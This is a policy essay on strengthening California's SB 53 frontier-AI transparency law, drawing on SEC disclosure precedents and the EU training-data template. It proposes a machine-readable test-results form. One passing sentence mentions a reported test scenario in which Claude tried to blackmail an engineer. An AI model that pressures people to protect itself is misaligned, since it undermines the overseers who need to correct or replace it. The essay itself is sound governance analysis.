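Adding SEC-style whistleblower awards to SB 53 would achieve little unless its penalties were raised. The maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, which would not meet the SEC's minimum for an award. Even if it did, a 30% share would be $300,000, and an AI researcher could lose more than that in pay and shares by being fired. An employee who believes that a developer has misled investors about safety can already go to the SEC, where the sums are far larger. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public makes that route more important.

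### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

According to NYU Stern, industry groups that opposed SB 315, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, argued that it was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. NYU Stern replies that companies have until 2028 to prepare and that a legal duty will create demand for auditors. This reply is plausible for checks of compliance, which resemble work that audit firms already do, but less convincing for checks of adequacy, where the missing standards are the main problem.

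Roughly 24 people could audit ten AI developers four times a year, if each audit took as much work as METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. That assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But auditors would need skills that AI companies pay a great deal for. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

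Computing is another cost. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of OpenAI's July intrusion used about $400,000 of credits. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that counts as large, but a lot for a nonprofit. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) objects that oversight may be impossible as well as too expensive, and that laws like California's go out of date almost immediately.

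Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. SB 315 lets developers make auditors work on company premises and restrict what the auditors note, copy or keep. This protects the model but may weaken the audit. American financial auditors have to keep their working papers for seven years, partly so that PCAOB inspectors can check whether they did the work. An AI auditor who leaves the building without notes could not show an inspector how they reached their conclusion.

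California has started building a supply of AI auditors before requiring anyone to use them. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for the state to certify "independent verification organizations" by 2028, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still working out how to handle conflicts of interest and audit a technology with so many uses. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards of independence.

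The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and others, published on 10 November, recommends that California strengthen this evaluation system, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. According to the report, the state must choose early on how detailed frameworks should be, since SB 53 lets developers design their own practices but relies on officials to verify them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

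Eight days later, California's Government Operations Agency went further. It proposed that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Auditors could then judge adequacy against standards the company had not written. Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision will fall to the next governor and the Legislature.

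## Drafting a duty that an empty document cannot meet

A regulator or court can easily tell that a fact is missing from a disclosure if the law has named that fact in advance. SB 53 names very few. When a large developer releases a frontier model, the California Legislature requires it to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A company could try to satisfy the whole requirement with this invented text:

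> We assessed the model for catastrophic risks as our framework describes. The results supported release. We involved third-party evaluators to the extent we considered appropriate. We also took the other steps in our framework.

These 35 words include a sentence on every required item, and the company could write them before it trained the model. The third sentence might be true even if the company hired nobody, because it may have decided that no involvement was appropriate. A court might well reject the text, but the company would risk at most $1 million. The act also lets companies put the information in a longer document such as a system card, so these sentences could appear on page 90.

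### A redrafted clause

The clause in the table is a made-up example. It would replace the duty to summarize risk assessments, and would also require frameworks to include some minimum content.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | This section exists so that a specialist outside the company can judge how dangerous a model is without relying on the developer's own conclusions. |
| Facts | A large developer that releases a frontier model shall complete the state's machine-readable form and put it at the front of the transparency report. For biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and for loss of control, the form shall have one entry for each test that the developer ran on any version of the model. Each entry shall give the dates, version, safeguards, testers, time, tools, number of runs, every score, the limit, the date the developer set the limit, and what it did about any score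 above the limit. |
| Empty answers | If there is nothing to report, the developer shall write "none" or "not tested" and give the reason. If it withholds a score to protect a secret, it shall say whether the score was above the limit and give the score to the state in confidence. A blank counts as a failure to publish. A large developer that releases a model without a form shall publish the reason. |
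| Context | The developer shall add any other fact needed to keep its answers from misleading that specialist. |
| Framework | For each risk, the framework shall set a measurable limit that the developer's models have not reached, name the test for it, and say what the developer will do, and how soon, if a model exceeds it. A change takes effect only when the developer publishes it. |
| Avoidance | If a main purpose of an arrangement is to avoid this section, a court shall apply the section as if the developer had not made the arrangement. |
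| Signature | The executive who approved the release shall certify that they asked for every test result and know of none missing from the form. |
| Better answers | If an answer does not serve the purpose of this section, the state may write to the developer and explain why. The developer shall give a fuller answer within 15 working days. The state shall publish both letters, without any secrets. |
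| Revision | The state shall revise the list of facts every two years. The old list applies until a new one replaces it. |

The invented company whose virologists tested its model in March and May would have to complete the entry for biology roughly like this:

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Test | 40 questions that virologists consider hard to answer from published work |
| Version and safeguards | Release version, safeguards off |
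| Testers and time | Four virologists from an outside laboratory, three weeks each time |
| Tools | March: web search. May: web search and software for planning experiments |
| Runs and scores | Two runs: 11 in March, 19 in May |
| Limit | 15, set in January |
| Response to a score above the limit | Added a filter for questions about pathogens; did not repeat the test with the filter on |
| Not tested | A version with extra training in biology, because of cost |

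The rule on withheld scores adapts one from American securities law. Companies can keep an executive's performance targets secret if publishing them would cause competitive harm, but they must then tell readers how hard the targets will be to reach, according to the SEC's *Staff Observations in the Review of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2007).

Several other parts of the draft address problems with SB 53. A developer would have to publish a relaxed limit before acting on it, which SB 53 does not require. The duty to add context extends the law on half-truths to the form, and the avoidance rule lets a court disregard arrangements like those in the tax cases. An official who can demand a better answer can also get missing numbers that a court could not supply.

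### Trying to get around the clause

Vague wording would help a company least, because it can't enter "rigorous" as the number of runs. The company could still be vague about its tools or its response to a high score, and the state would then have to send it a letter.

The company could also surround its May result with hundreds of harmless tests. But each test gets only one entry, no matter how often the company ran it, and readers could sort the entries by score, so the extra tests would hide much less than a 120-page system card does.

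Companies could still comply by making weak promises. A limit of 39 correct answers out of 40 is measurable, and the company's model has not reached it. The state could ask for an explanation but could not reject the limit. Readers could at least compare 39 with another developer's 15, which they cannot do with two promises to exercise judgment. To prevent weak promises, the state would have to set the limits itself.

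Selective testing is harder to stop than hiding results. To hide the May result, an executive would have to sign a false statement that an auditor or employee could expose. But the company could decide in April not to run the May test. The form would then show a real test with a reassuring score, and a reader would have to notice that the virologists had only web search. The clause makes skipping the test more tempting, because every result goes on the form. Staff could also try dangerous questions informally and never record a score.

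The clause also keeps SB 53's computing threshold. The avoidance rule would cover a developer that outsourced some training just to stay below the threshold, but not one that built an equally dangerous model with less computing. That developer would only have to publish a sentence saying that its model was below the threshold. This would still be better than the current silence, because researchers and legislators would know which models the law doesn't cover.

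### Executive-pay tables

In 1992 the SEC moved from mostly narrative disclosure of executives' pay to tables, according to *Preparing Proxy Statements Under the SEC's New Rules*. In 2006 it revised the tables and added an open-ended narrative, the Compensation Discussion and Analysis, in which companies explain how and why they chose the amounts. Companies therefore had to cover the same subject in both fixed tables and free text.

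SEC staff reviewed 350 companies' executive pay disclosures under the new rules. They had relatively few comments on the tables, where they found no common problems, but many on the narrative. Companies described their pay philosophies at length without explaining how these had led to the actual amounts, and the SEC asked a significant number to replace boilerplate about individual performance. Performance targets drew the most comments. The SEC had let companies judge whether their targets were material, and many mentioned targets without disclosing them. John White, who ran the division responsible, said that "far too often meaningful analysis is missing," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *SEC Wants More 'Meaningful' Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2007).

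This is good evidence that companies complete tables more reliably than narratives, but not that investors learned more from the tables. There is some evidence that the 2006 rules as a whole were informative. *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports* (Ferri, Zheng and Zou, 2017) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news at companies under the new rules. An investor who knows what a chief executive's bonus depends on can better judge whether the executive has a reason to inflate profits.

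The rules were much less successful at restraining pay. They lowered the threshold for disclosing perks, such as personal use of a company jet, from $50,000 to $10,000. The value of disclosed perks roughly tripled in the first year, according to HR Daily Advisor's *Disclosure Rules Reveal Boom In Executive Perks*, though some of the increase must reflect the lower threshold. *The Economic Consequences of Perk Disclosure* (Grinstein, Weinbaum and Yehuda, 2017) found that companies disclosing perks for the first time cut them the next year but raised other pay enough to offset the cut. Companies that had already been disclosing perks increased them after seeing what others gave.

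Companies also had to name the "peer" companies they used as benchmarks for pay. Many had been choosing peers with highly paid chief executives, which made their own pay look normal. In *The Dynamics of Compensation Peer Benchmarking*, Faulkender and Yang (2012) followed these lists for three years after the rule and found that companies added peers with higher-paid executives and dropped peers with lower-paid ones. The bias increased at companies with large boards or busy directors, but not at those where large institutional investors or the directors owned many of the shares. In *Assessing the Effects of Mandated Compensation Disclosures*, Brandon Gipper found that the narrative was associated with higher pay.

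Something similar could happen with AI. If every developer published its limit on the same form, the strictest developer could cite the others' limits to justify relaxing its own, much as Anthropic's earlier policy allowed. The clause would let outsiders see such a change, but they would also need a way to resist it, which the large shareholders apparently had.

### The EU's training-data template

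The EU has tried a fixed format for AI. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

The template is a six-page form in three sections. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the type and approximate amount of data. In the second, it describes its sources under separate headings, such as public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers respect for copyright holders' opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Some answers can be very broad. For text, the provider ticks one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion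 to 10 trillion tokens. Slaughter and May point out in *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* that the template also requires less detail about licensed data.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed 242 measures for grading completed templates. The measures assess transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). An exhaustive search in January 2026 found only five summaries. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80, graded 64 of them, and listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The AI Office gained the power to fine providers on 2 August, which may explain some of the increase, and is now investigating compliance.

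Completed summaries vary widely in quality. The one for Apertus, a model from the publicly funded Swiss AI Initiative, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. The developers of Apertus used openly available data, so they had little to lose by naming it. OpenAI, which has rivals and copyright lawsuits to worry about, disclosed much less on the same form. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness, and 27 of the 64 summaries received a D+ or worse. The grades are the judgments of researchers who are also campaigning for better summaries.

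AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes flaws in the summaries available in August. The template requires providers to list the main websites they scraped, but none had done so. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't specify which version, so readers could not check which pages it contained. Some also used noncommittal wording. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, and Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date. Google published one summary for a family of models, and OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, separate from its model documentation.

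A template makes omissions easy to spot. The researchers could count the missing websites because the template had a place for them, whereas someone reading OpenAI's summary under California's AB 2013 has to argue about what a "high-level summary" should contain. But a company can still leave a box blank or fill it with vague words, so somebody has to make the company complete it.

### Comment letters

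SEC staff review a company's filing and write to the company if something is unclear or missing. The company can supply the information, argue that the rules do not require it, or agree to change the document. The staff later publish both sides of the correspondence. In the 2007 pay review, they waited at least 45 days after finishing with a company before publishing.

The letters in that review were fairly gentle. Most comments concerned future filings, and companies had to confirm in writing that they would comply and explain how, according to Troutman's *SEC Issues Executive Compensation Report*. Few if any had to correct past filings, according to CCBJ's *The SEC Releases Report On Executive Compensation Disclosure*. But Mondaq's *SEC Staff Observations on Executive Compensation Disclosure* warned at the time that companies that ignored the staff's guidance might face delays in raising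 money.

There is reasonable evidence that the letters change what companies write. Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Wu Tucker (2018) found that companies that had received no letter about their risk-factor disclosures changed those disclosures more if the SEC had written to the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. Because the letters are public, a regulator can influence an industry by writing to a few companies. Rick Johnston and Reining Petacchi (2017) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after companies had resolved the SEC's comments, which suggests that investors found the filings more informative.

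The evidence on conduct is less encouraging. Robinson, Xue and Yu (2011), in *Determinants of Disclosure Noncompliance and the Effect of the SEC Review*, counted the defects that the SEC had criticised in the pay disclosures, but could not show that companies with more defects reduced excess pay the following year.

California would need to change the SEC's method in two ways. Waiting for the next filing works for annual reports, but AI developers replace their models within months, so the clause gives them 15 working days to improve the current form. The state also has no equivalent of the SEC's power to hold up a share sale, so it would need a penalty for companies that ignore a letter, probably above SB 53's $1 million.

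SEC staff also comment on the documents for a company's first public share sale, and later publish their letters. Those letters could eventually show whether the SEC prompted Anthropic to add the statement that it had already missed an acceleration in its own development.

### What the clause would cost

A developer that has run its tests properly already has most of the facts on the form, so the main work would be collecting and checking them. The form need not make reports longer. SEC staff told companies that "shorter, crisper, and clearer would often be better". But a developer may run the same test automatically on hundreds of versions during training. Reporting every score would take a large data file, even with one entry per test, so the state might reasonably accept the lowest, average and highest scores instead.

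Some answers, such as a description of unusual testing tools, could reveal trade secrets, but companies can also use secrecy as an excuse. Robinson and colleagues found that defective pay disclosures were more common where chief executives were overpaid, and found no evidence linking the defects to the cost of revealing secrets. But *Compensation Disclosure and Information Transparency*, a dissertation on the same rules, found less disclosure both at companies with more valuable secrets and at those with powerful managers. The clause allows for both real secrets and excuses by letting a company withhold a score from the public but not from the state. The state would then have to protect a collection of sensitive test results from hackers.

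The list of facts would also go out of date. The SEC's 1992 tables gave no total for an executive's pay, and the SEC took 14 years to add one. Trombetta, in the *California Law Review*, complains that the SEC has not updated its perk rules since 2006, and that companies use loopholes in them to obscure benefits such as personal flights. The companies the SEC has recently penalised all paid less than their hidden perks were worth. Legislators could force regular updates by making the list expire after two years, but developers could then end the duty by delaying its replacement. The clause therefore keeps the old list in force, so if officials don't update it, companies will keep reporting on obsolete tests.

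Companies might also treat the form as a maximum. No law required Anthropic to describe the fictional scenario in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and a company that had completed an official form might leave such findings out. The pay review suggests that not every company would. About two-thirds of the 350 companies added tables or charts that the rules did not require, and SEC staff found nearly all of them helpful.

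All of this depends on having people to read the forms. If eight developers each released five models a year, and two specialists spent a week on each form, the work would take 80 person-weeks, or less than two full-time jobs. That is a small team by the SEC's standards. The newsletter *The Staff's Executive Compensation Comment Letters* (2007) reported that a special SEC task force was writing to as many as 300 companies. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* notes that SB 53 created no dedicated regulator, and ARI expected the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. California would therefore have to find people with the right expertise and an agency to employ them.

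### What needs a new law

California's attorney general could do a little of this now. The office could publish a model form, announce that it would treat a completed one as good evidence of compliance, and write to companies whose summaries look empty. SB 53's ban on misleading statements already achieves much of what the duty to add context would. But the state could not fine a company for ignoring the form if the company's own summary met the statute. California also prohibits "underground regulations", general rules that an agency enforces without formally adopting them.

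Formal regulations would need a new law too, because SB 53 delegates very little. Neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the Department of Technology can decide what a transparency report has to contain. The Office can set up channels for reports and decide which federal incident-reporting rules can replace California's. The Department can only recommend new definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

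| Part of the clause | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Form and list of facts | Voluntary model form now; a binding one needs a law | The state's new AI office could probably require it by regulation |
| "None" and "not tested" | As above | As above |
| Minimum content for frameworks | New law | Partly by regulation, since the act already requires detail |
| Avoidance rule | New law, though courts must already read SB 53 liberally | New law |
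| Signature | New law | Possibly by regulation |
| Power to demand a better answer | Informal letters now; a deadline and penalty need a law | Possibly by regulation |
| Regular revision | New law | The office could commit to it |

New York is better placed because the RAISE Act lets its office add reporting requirements. However, developers could challenge a regulation that went beyond the act. The office also has no track record yet, because the act is not in force. The European Commission can revise its own template without new legislation, and the AI Act lets it demand further information from providers.

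California may soon have a chance to change its law. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra responded to Governor Newsom's November proposals by promising to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. California bills usually take effect the following January, and an earlier start generally requires an urgency clause passed by a two-thirds vote or some other special route (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Without an earlier start, a clause passed in 2027 would first apply to models released in 2028.
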